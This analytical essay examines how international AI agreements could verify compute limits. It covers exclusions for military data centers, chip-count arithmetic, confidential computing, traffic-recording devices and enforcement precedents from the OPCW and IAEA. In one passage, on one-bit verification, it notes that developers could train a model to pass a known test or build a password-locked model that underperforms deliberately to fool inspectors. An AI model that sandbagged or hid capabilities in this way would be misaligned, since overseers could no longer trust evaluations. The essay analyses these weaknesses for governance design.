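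How hard it is for inspectors to find AI sites depends on the purpose of the agreement. If governments want to stop anyone from ever reaching a fixed level of AI capability, inspectors will have to look for smaller and smaller sites and will eventually be unable to find them. If governments only want to monitor the most capable models at any given time, the inspectors' job is easier because the leading developers will probably still use very large sites.

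Some technical proposals do not address hidden sites. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 draft on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a way for rival governments to check declared data centers without trusting each other's chips. Devices would copy the traffic between machines and give inspectors only a digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors would later choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to give the matching data to a secure on-site computer, which would check it against the rules without revealing it.

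The design does not address the possibility that a government and its companies could together build data centers that inspectors know nothing about. Its author considers this a very important problem but expects the solutions to be more political than technical. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. These limits are reasonable for technical papers, but a national authority that shields a program is taking part in that kind of collusion, which even a perfect system for checking declared data centers would not expose.

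## Limiting exclusions and inspecting classified AI sites

If an agreement lets a government exclude a data center from inspection, the government doesn't have to hide it. If inspectors found 20,000 chips missing from a country's declared sites, its national authority could truthfully reply that they were in an excluded military building, and the inspectors could not investigate further. Drafters of an AI agreement therefore have to decide whether to allow exclusions and how much computing power they may cover.

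### Why governments will ask for exclusions

The leading AI powers would probably refuse an agreement that opened all their military computing to foreign inspectors. The United States has a national-security exclusion even in nuclear agreements that do not limit its weapons, whereas an AI agreement might limit military programs directly. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never accepted significant restraint on a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. If that is right, negotiators who insist on access to every site may fail to secure any inspections.

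Inspections can also expose secrets. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. An army that relies on AI would have a similar worry about its data centers, since an enemy that knows where they are can bomb them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes criminal penalties for verification staff who leak. But these penalties won't deter an inspector who secretly works for her own country's intelligence service and expects its protection.

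Some military AI would have to stay outside an agreement because nobody knows how to check it. Inspectors might confirm which model a drone carries, but the army could install a different one the next day. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on AI weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" degree today, and to a limited degree after five years of serious work. It projects that states could verify rules on data centers by then. Leaving out drones and missiles would weaken a limit on training only slightly, because nobody is likely to train a frontier model on the chips inside them.

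The case against exclusions is that they cover the sites other governments most want to check. A rival that can't see inside a site has to plan for its worst possible use. If the site has enough chips to train a frontier model, the rival may assume that one is being trained there and train its own. The exclusion would then undermine the agreement even if the site were used only to translate intercepted telephone calls.

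### How many chips an exclusion could cover

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and lets a state keep inspectors away from 20,000 chips. The limit still applies to those chips, but inspectors cannot check whether the state is complying there.

The calculation assumes that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic (the higher H100 figure used earlier was for less precise arithmetic). It also assumes that the chips achieve 40 percent of that speed, run day and night, and lose no speed by working together.

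20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

The state could therefore break the limit in less than five months. With 2,000 chips it would need about four years, and the model would probably be out of date by then. An exclusion with no cap would defeat the limit, but a small one might do little damage.

Technical progress weakens any fixed cap. Better chips reach 10²⁶ operations sooner. Better algorithms let a state build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so it could get what the limit was meant to prevent without exceeding it. The next table uses the trends mentioned earlier, in which the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year and the work done per watt grows by 60 percent. It assumes that each new chip uses as much power as the one it replaces.

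| Excluded chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations today | Time to match that model in two years, with better algorithms | With better algorithms and new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 145 days | 16 days | 6 days |
| 2,000 | 4 years | 161 days | 63 days |
| 200 | 40 years | 4.4 years | 1.7 years |

After two years of such progress, keeping a four-year delay would require lowering the cap from 2,000 chips to about 87. These trends may not last, but an agreement that left its cap unchanged for a decade would depend on them stopping almost immediately.

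*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that how much inspectors should worry about a perfect system that covers only 80 percent of a state's hardware depends on the purpose of the agreement. For a limit on training, it also depends on how many chips the state has. If a state has 10,000 chips, the uncovered fifth is 2,000 chips, which would take four years to reach the limit, while a state with a million chips would have 200,000 uncovered and could reach it in two weeks. The cap on excluded chips should therefore be a number rather than a percentage.

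The limit on chips at excluded sites should also apply to the country's total across all such sites. If each site could have 2,000 chips, a country with ten sites could have 20,000, and engineers might be able to train one model across all of them.

A limit on large training runs can still work with a small exclusion from inspection, but a ban on using AI to attack power stations could hardly work with any, because even a few chips can run an existing model.

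### Drawing the boundary

An agreement could define an exclusion in at least four ways:

| What defines the exclusion | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Listed buildings on military bases | The state can move more chips into them |
| Activity | Running models, but not training them | Inspectors outside can't tell which the chips are doing |
| Funder | Work that the defense ministry pays for | A small contract could cover a large commercial cluster |
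| Total computing power | 2,000 chips of a stated type, nationwide | Somebody has to count the excluded chips |

Only a cap on total computing power limits how much training a state could do in secret. The other definitions are still useful alongside it. For example, an agreement could let a state exclude 2,000 chips, provided they are all in listed buildings and are used only to run models.

Hardware could help enforce the last condition. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer text queries. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to one another and an outside connection that is fast enough for text but too slow for training. Inspectors would have to check and monitor the cabling but would not need to see any code. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. The method could fail if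 engineers learned to train models with much less communication, which a state would have a strong incentive to attempt.

The agreement could also require a state to notify the inspectorate of each exclusion, as Britain does when it withdraws nuclear material from safeguards. The notice need only give the number of chips, but other governments could use that number to estimate what share of the country's computing goes to military AI. A state that considers the share secret will resist giving notice, but the inspectorate cannot apply the cap without these notices.

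An expiry date would force officials to justify each exclusion again if they wanted to keep it. If exclusions lapsed after a year, a forgotten one would end without anyone having to cancel it. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests allowing a small number of exemptions at first and gradually tightening the limits, so that governments have time to learn whether inspections are as dangerous as they fear.

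Outside review is harder to arrange. A domestic judge could check that an excluded site meets the agreement's terms, but foreign governments might not trust the judge. They would trust a reviewer from a neutral country more, but that reviewer would learn more than the host state wants any foreigner to know. One compromise is a mixed panel that sees the evidence and publishes only its verdict.

Drafters also need a rule for when officials don't yet know whether a site is sensitive. The Pentagon leaves nuclear projects out of the American declaration while their sensitivity is undecided. An AI agreement could reverse that default without immediately exposing any secrets. A site whose status was undecided would count against the cap right away, but inspectors would stay away for 60 days. If the state had not claimed an exclusion by then, the site would be open to inspection.

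The state could also give inspectors a sealed list of its excluded sites. It would record each site's location and contents and hand over a cryptographic commitment to each entry, a short string of characters computed from the entry's text. The string does not reveal the entry, but it would no longer match if the state later changed a word. The state would reveal each entry after an agreed delay, or when inspectors challenged it.

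Suppose the list has ten entries, two of them false, and inspectors open and check one new entry a year, chosen at random. They have a 20 percent chance of finding a false entry in the first year and about a 53 percent chance within three years. The state could still omit a site, but if inspectors later discovered it, the state could not claim that it had been on the list all along.

### Counting chips inside a classified building

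Inspectors would find it hard to enforce a small cap on excluded chips from outside the sites. The chip balance described earlier had a standard error of 15,000 chips for a country with a million, which is too imprecise to check a cap of 2,000. Inspectors would have to count the excluded chips on site, using managed access.

Before the visit, the operator would give the inspectors a floor plan and the number of chips in each rack. Staff would switch off screens, cover unrelated equipment and lead the inspectors along an agreed route. The inspectors would count the racks, pick some at random for staff to open, and compare the chips and serial numbers with the operator's list. They would then seal the racks and put cameras at the doors to record any hardware that enters or leaves. They would return at random times and whenever the operator replaced equipment.

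Managed access may work better in a data center than in a weapons laboratory, because an inspector who walks past a rack learns almost nothing about what it is computing. Cameras and vibration sensors can detect when someone opens a rack, and they do not record its computations. However, a power meter that takes 1,000 readings a second can reveal data from the model running on the chips, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, but averages over longer periods do not pose the same danger.

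States could begin physical inspections now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as "currently deployable", though they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The same paper cites a more demanding auditing standard that adds short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed that standard do not consider it technically or organizationally feasible yet. Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they are used for.

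The sites around a data center can be more sensitive than the data center itself. A government might refuse a visit because inspectors would have to drive past a new missile, just as the Pentagon can exclude a university reactor because of the Army laboratory next door. *Verification for International AI Governance* advises states to build AI data centers away from sensitive military and industrial sites where possible. This is one of the cheapest measures available before construction starts, but moving a finished data center would be very expensive. A military may also prefer to use its own bases because they already have guards and fences. An agreement could allow this but bar a state that puts a new data center on a base from citing the location as a reason to exclude it.

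### Releasing only a yes or a no

A person or machine has to examine a classified site's work to determine whether the site has broken a rule. The state will want assurance that no information except the verdict leaves the site.

Inspectors could check a state's classified records using confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips that lets two parties run a program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The state and the inspectorate would first agree on a question, such as whether a particular job used more than 10²⁶ operations, and both would read the program that answers it. The state would then load its records, the inspectorate would load any secret test material, and the computer would release only a yes or no before erasing the data.

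A human assessor could answer questions that are too vague for a program. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes an assessor who examines agreed parts of the data inside a guarded building and sends out one bit for each judgment, perhaps with a flag that both sides can see from far away. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in controlled rooms, which provides some precedent. But because nobody can erase an assessor's memory, she might have to accept a ban of several years on working for a government or a leading AI company. In an extreme case she might have to live in isolation for years, which the paper describes as unworkable in most situations.

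Even one-bit answers can reveal a lot when combined, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million possibilities. A state would therefore want to limit the number of questions and refuse those that probe its methods. It would also want to read each test first, which would help it cheat, because developers who know the test can train a model to pass it. They could also build a model that performs badly unless the user supplies a password, and the machine would accurately report that such a model had passed.

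*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also states that researchers have no test for whether an AI system will cause harm as objective as the physical measurements used to verify missiles. A yes-or-no answer about a model's abilities therefore deserves less trust than one about the size of a training run. The hardware is another weak point. Chips with confidential computing are already on sale, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

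### Recording what a classified cluster does

A state can pass a yes-or-no test by loading the machine with records of an innocent job instead of the real one. Inspectors therefore need independent evidence of what the cluster did, which narrow-purpose hardware could provide.

The two sides would design a simple device together, or inspect each other's, and install it on the cluster's data cables. As in the fingerprinting design described earlier, the device would send inspectors only a commitment to the passing data. The state would keep the data but could not later substitute a different job, because that job's data would not match the commitment.

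*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the link between the whole cluster and the outside world. This requires few devices, but a classified cluster may have no outside link, and staff may carry data in on drives. Inspectors would then also want devices between groups of chips inside the building. The traffic within each group is probably too heavy to record.

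A separate device is attractive mainly because it can be simple. An advanced AI chip is so complex that nobody can verify its whole structure without destroying it, and adding a new monitoring feature to such chips would take years. A factory with older technology could make the separate devices, and they would also work with chips already in use. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that engineers might design, build and deploy them after as little as several months of focused work, but it leaves their cost at scale open. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect that states could get around such devices until research has made substantial progress.

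A more intrusive design places a secure processor beside each AI chip, where it can save snapshots of the chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years. In some designs the enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering, and military commanders might reasonably object to having that in a system soldiers depend on.

None of these devices shows whether the work was allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes its device's output as raw evidence that other methods must check. A state might also hide information in data that looks like noise, such as the last digits of a timestamp.

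### Re-running samples in a jointly trusted data center

The records could be checked in a data center that both sides trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* would put it in a neutral country, with both sides inspecting the hardware and watching the building. A check of a classified site would go roughly as follows:

1. The recording devices send the inspectors commitments to everything the site does.
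2. After an agreed delay, the inspectors choose a few commitments at random.
3. The state sends the matching data to the trusted center in encrypted form.
4. The center confirms that the data fits the commitments.
5. It runs part of the job again and compares the result with the state's record, then applies the inspectors' tests.
6. Both sides learn the verdict, and the center erases the data.

Random sampling suits a limit on training because breaking the limit takes a lot of computing. A site with 20,000 chips would have to divert about 7,900 of them, or 40 percent of its chip-hours, to pass 10²⁶ operations within a year. If inspectors checked ten chip-hours at random, and each check exposed any false record, they would have a better than 99 percent chance of catching the diversion. Real checks would be less reliable, but inspectors could do more of them.

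Sampling is very unlikely to catch a small violation. If one job in 100,000 were a forbidden cyberattack, inspectors who checked 300 jobs would have a 0.3 percent chance of finding one. The center also could not properly re-run a job that used the internet, because the websites may have changed and the model could have sent data out through them.

The two sides would also argue about the delay. A military would want its data to be old before it leaves the country, but a six-month delay would be too long for a site that can break the limit in 145 days.

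Construction of the center could plausibly start now, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. Few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states, and both sides would have reason to attack the center. The center could disconnect from all networks, since its work is not urgent, but the two sides would then find it harder to monitor. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". A military might also refuse to send its most secret model to another country in any form.

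### Inspecting a site without knowing where it is

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes data centers in shipping containers for a military that cannot reveal where its chips are. Both sides would fill and inspect a container in a joint facility, then seal it with sensors and recording devices inside. The military could take it anywhere, and the container would keep sending evidence through the military's own network, which would conceal its location. If it lost contact for longer than an agreed time, the military would have to bring it back for inspection.

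An adversary might still find the container by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and comparing when the sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce this risk. Repairs would also be difficult, because technicians could not replace a broken chip without returning the container to the joint facility.

Under the same proposal, rivals could agree to use containers only for running models and keep all training in large data centers at known locations. If the agreement collapsed, each side could attack the other's training sites, but some of the models that each side's forces relied on would survive, so neither would gain as much by striking first.

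The proposal calls the idea "highly speculative", and nobody is known to have built such a container for this purpose. If it worked, a government could no longer argue that inspection must reveal where its military chips are, and it would need a better reason for an exclusion. Until then, negotiators who want the major powers to sign will probably have to accept some excluded chips. A low national cap on those chips, with inspectors allowed in to count them, will give more protection than any promise about what they are for.

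## What an inspectorate can do when it disbelieves a national authority

Even a low cap on excluded chips will fail if guards stop inspectors from entering the building to count them. The inspectors can ask the national authority for an explanation, seek wider access and report what happened. But only governments can vote that a state has broken an agreement and penalize it.

The OPCW and the IAEA have both gone through this sequence with states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a version of it for AI.

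| Step | OPCW | IAEA | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Staff query declarations; a member can question another through the Council | Staff query the state's reports | Any party can question another |
| Wider access | Another member must request a challenge inspection | Staff can ask for a special inspection; if the state refuses, the Board can demand it | The United States and China must both approve a challenge inspection |
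| Finding of violation | Member states | The Board, which has 35 member states | The United States and China together |
| Penalty | Members can suspend rights, recommend sanctions and refer the case to the UN | The Board can cut off assistance and refer the case to the UN; suspending rights takes a vote of all members | The two can demand hardware or call for sanctions; any party can also act alone |

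The OPCW's staff have little power to move a case forward on their own. In March 2026 Fernando Arias, then Director-General of the OPCW, told its Executive Council that allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war were of serious concern. The governments involved had exchanged views while the Council monitored, but none had sent a well-supported request for further action. Arias said his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative in situations such as this."

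The IAEA's staff can at least request a special inspection. In 1993 they requested one of two sites in North Korea where they suspected that nuclear waste would reveal undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board found North Korea non-compliant and reported it to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider leaving. North Korea suspended its withdrawal but left in 2003, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The request had made North Korea's refusal public, but it did not get inspectors into the sites.

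### "We cannot confirm" and "the state has violated"

On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026). Inspectors have been unable to verify the stockpile since the bombing, so the IAEA's deliberately worded finding would be the same whether the uranium was under rubble or in a secret tunnel.

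The evidence that inspectors need depends on what they claim:

- "We cannot confirm the declaration" requires a record of what they tried to check and why they could not.
- "The state has violated its duty to cooperate" also requires proof that it owed them the access or information and had no adequate excuse.
- "The state has diverted material" requires evidence about the material itself, such as particles at an undeclared site or a shortfall that the state's accounts cannot explain.

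Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). That may be true of a collapsed tunnel, but it is a less convincing reason for withholding updated reports on nuclear material, since officials could write down what they moved and what they think was buried without digging. They may fear, however, that such a report would help the countries that bombed Iran choose new targets.

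An AI inspectorate that found 30,000 chips missing from a country's accounts should begin by reporting that it cannot confirm the declaration. If the national authority then withheld serial numbers that the agreement required, inspectors could report a violation without knowing where the chips were. They should allege a covert data center only if they had other evidence of one, since gaps in a state's accounts can be misleading, as they were in Iraq.

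### Syria loses its vote

OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights on 21 April 2021, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. The OPCW had never done this to a member. Syria had missed the Executive Council's 90-day deadline to declare its remaining weapons. It could no longer vote, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the organization, but it remained a member and still had to admit inspectors. The members agreed that Syria would regain its rights once it had done what the Council asked.

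The penalty was too weak to change Assad's calculation. His government was fighting for survival in a civil war and needed nerve agents more than a vote in The Hague. Syria later refused a visa to one of the OPCW's experts, and talks about its declaration stalled for more than a year. Its cooperation had already been poor for years, so it may have used the suspension mainly as an excuse.

Anything stronger had to come from the UN Security Council. In 2013 the Council had decided to impose measures if Syria did not comply, but choosing them required another vote. When Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them.

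### Iran's non-compliance finding

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Solomon (2025) said in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, a statement for the four Western governments behind the resolution, that Iran still had a chance to comply before the Board reported it to the Security Council.

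Israel began bombing Iran the next day. By the end of June the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information. These dates come from the text of an IAEA report that Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published.

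Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has questioned whether the IAEA was providing political cover for attacks, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. The timing is weak evidence for this, because a large air campaign takes far longer than a day to prepare. But even a government that rejects Araghchi's theory could conclude that a finding of violation may help its enemies justify an attack. It would then have more reason to prevent such a finding, by keeping inspectors out or lying to them.

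The Board took almost 15 months to refer Iran to the Security Council after finding it non-compliant. In June 2026 it voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to express regret that Iran had done nothing for a year to remedy its non-compliance, according to Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026). On 9 September it voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to make the referral. After the Board's previous referral of Iran, in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and then sanctioned it repeatedly for refusing. This time the Arms Control Association considered action unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral.

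### A penalty that does not need a new vote

The UN sanctions now in force against Iran returned through a procedure known as snapback. The Security Council had lifted them under the 2015 nuclear deal, but they would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto normally protects the accused state, but here a permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto the resolution to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*.

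Russia and China say the procedure was legally flawed, and they have weakened it in other ways. The committee that should oversee the sanctions has no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The Secretary-General proposed experts to monitor compliance, but the Council never approved them. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) adds that Western governments may set up their own monitoring team, as they did after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of the North Korea sanctions in 2024.

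Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy snapback, but they would also have to protect its administration. If sanctions returned automatically but appointing each monitor required a vote, the accused state's allies would block the appointments.

As of 19 November 2026, none of this had led Iran to readmit inspectors to the sites bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*), though they had visited the Bushehr power plant in September. Iran's president has offered verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. War explains much of Iran's resistance, so the case provides little evidence of how a finding would work in peacetime.

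### When the suspect is a great power

Unlike Syria and Iran, which needed a permanent member of the Security Council to block resolutions for them, the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could not sanction either of them for hiding an AI program.

Removing the veto would not solve the whole problem. No OPCW member has a veto, but suspending a state's rights takes two-thirds of the members voting. Russia won 46 votes in its failed bid for a Council seat in November 2026. If those 46 states opposed suspending Russia and 87 supported it, the number that voted to suspend Syria, the motion would get 65.4 percent and fall just short. Some of the 46 might abstain, and then it could pass.

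Other governments may also fear losing the agreement. It could still cover 99 percent of the world's AI chips if a country with the other 1 percent left, but if the United States left, China would have little reason to stay. A government that suspected the United States of a small violation might therefore sensibly keep quiet to preserve inspections everywhere else. But a state that expects its partners to keep quiet can cheat a little more each year.

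### Who inspects whom

The leading powers could instead inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. In *Who Watches?*, a short study on Uppsala University's website, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. Like Andersson Sundén and colleagues, they found that the parties to bilateral agreements nearly always inspect each other. In agreements among more states, a body created by the treaty ran 26 percent of the mechanisms and an outside body ran 21 percent. Under the rest, the parties inspected each other.

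The pattern is different when one state suspects another. Separate bodies ran only 21 percent of all the mechanisms but carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications. On those figures, about 43 percent of their mechanisms involved challenges, compared with about 5 percent of those in which parties inspected each other. Chennery and colleagues infer that institutional credibility matters in hostile situations. That seems plausible, because an accused state can dismiss its rival's inspectors as spies. But there were only 13 challenge verifications, and a treaty's provision for challenge inspections can go unused, as it has under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

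One proposal is for governments to begin with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Bilateral oversight would help against a laboratory that deceives its government. When the government is shielding the laboratory, the oversight will work only if the other country can check the government too.

### The MIRI draft's response to suspected violations

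The MIRI draft combines a central technical body with separate American and Chinese verification efforts. The technical body must give both countries everything it learns, unfiltered, so neither has to trust its conclusions. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It also presumes that any unauthorized AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to prove what the model was for.

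A state that suspected another of a violation would notify it, and the suspect would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation were unsatisfactory, the accuser could ask the Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, to order a challenge inspection. The suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours, but it could reject individual inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

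Protective Actions include seizing chips, bombing data centers and sabotaging AI development through cyberattacks. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A state that acts must publicly explain its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate if it follows the rules.

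These deadlines are short for diplomacy, but at the speeds assumed earlier, a covert site with 20,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours, slightly less than the time its government has to acknowledge the complaint. The procedure could still stop the site from training a second model, or a much larger one.

The most serious weakness is that the Council decides by consensus. If China suspected the United States of hiding a data center, the United States would have to approve the inspection and then vote to find itself in violation. A government that had ordered its national authority to hide the site would presumably refuse. The formal procedure would therefore work mainly against countries with no seat on the Council.

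China could still act alone, because the draft lets any party with credible evidence take Protective Actions without the Council's approval. The Council would review the action afterwards, but China could block a finding that it had acted wrongly. A dispute between the two leading powers could therefore escalate quickly from an unanswered question to sanctions, sabotage or force, with no neutral body able to settle the facts.

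Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data center could start a war, whatever the parties had promised about retaliation. The draft's commentary argues that states will protect themselves with or without permission, and that explicit rules strengthen deterrence and make misuse less likely. Written limits on targets might restrain an attacker. But a threat deters only if the other side believes it, and I doubt that either Washington or Beijing would expect the other to risk nuclear war over a disputed chip count.

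The researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and suggest building up to it in stages. To critics who fear that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments, they reply that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place could let a state break out of the agreement quickly, but hope that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would prevent this.

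A state could also leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, though it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The commentary acknowledges that North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how hard such rules are to enforce. As an alternative, it mentions chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. If a national authority kept inspectors out, other countries could let its licenses lapse without a Security Council vote or an air strike. However, they could do the same to a state that had done nothing wrong, and few militaries would accept chips that a rival could switch off.
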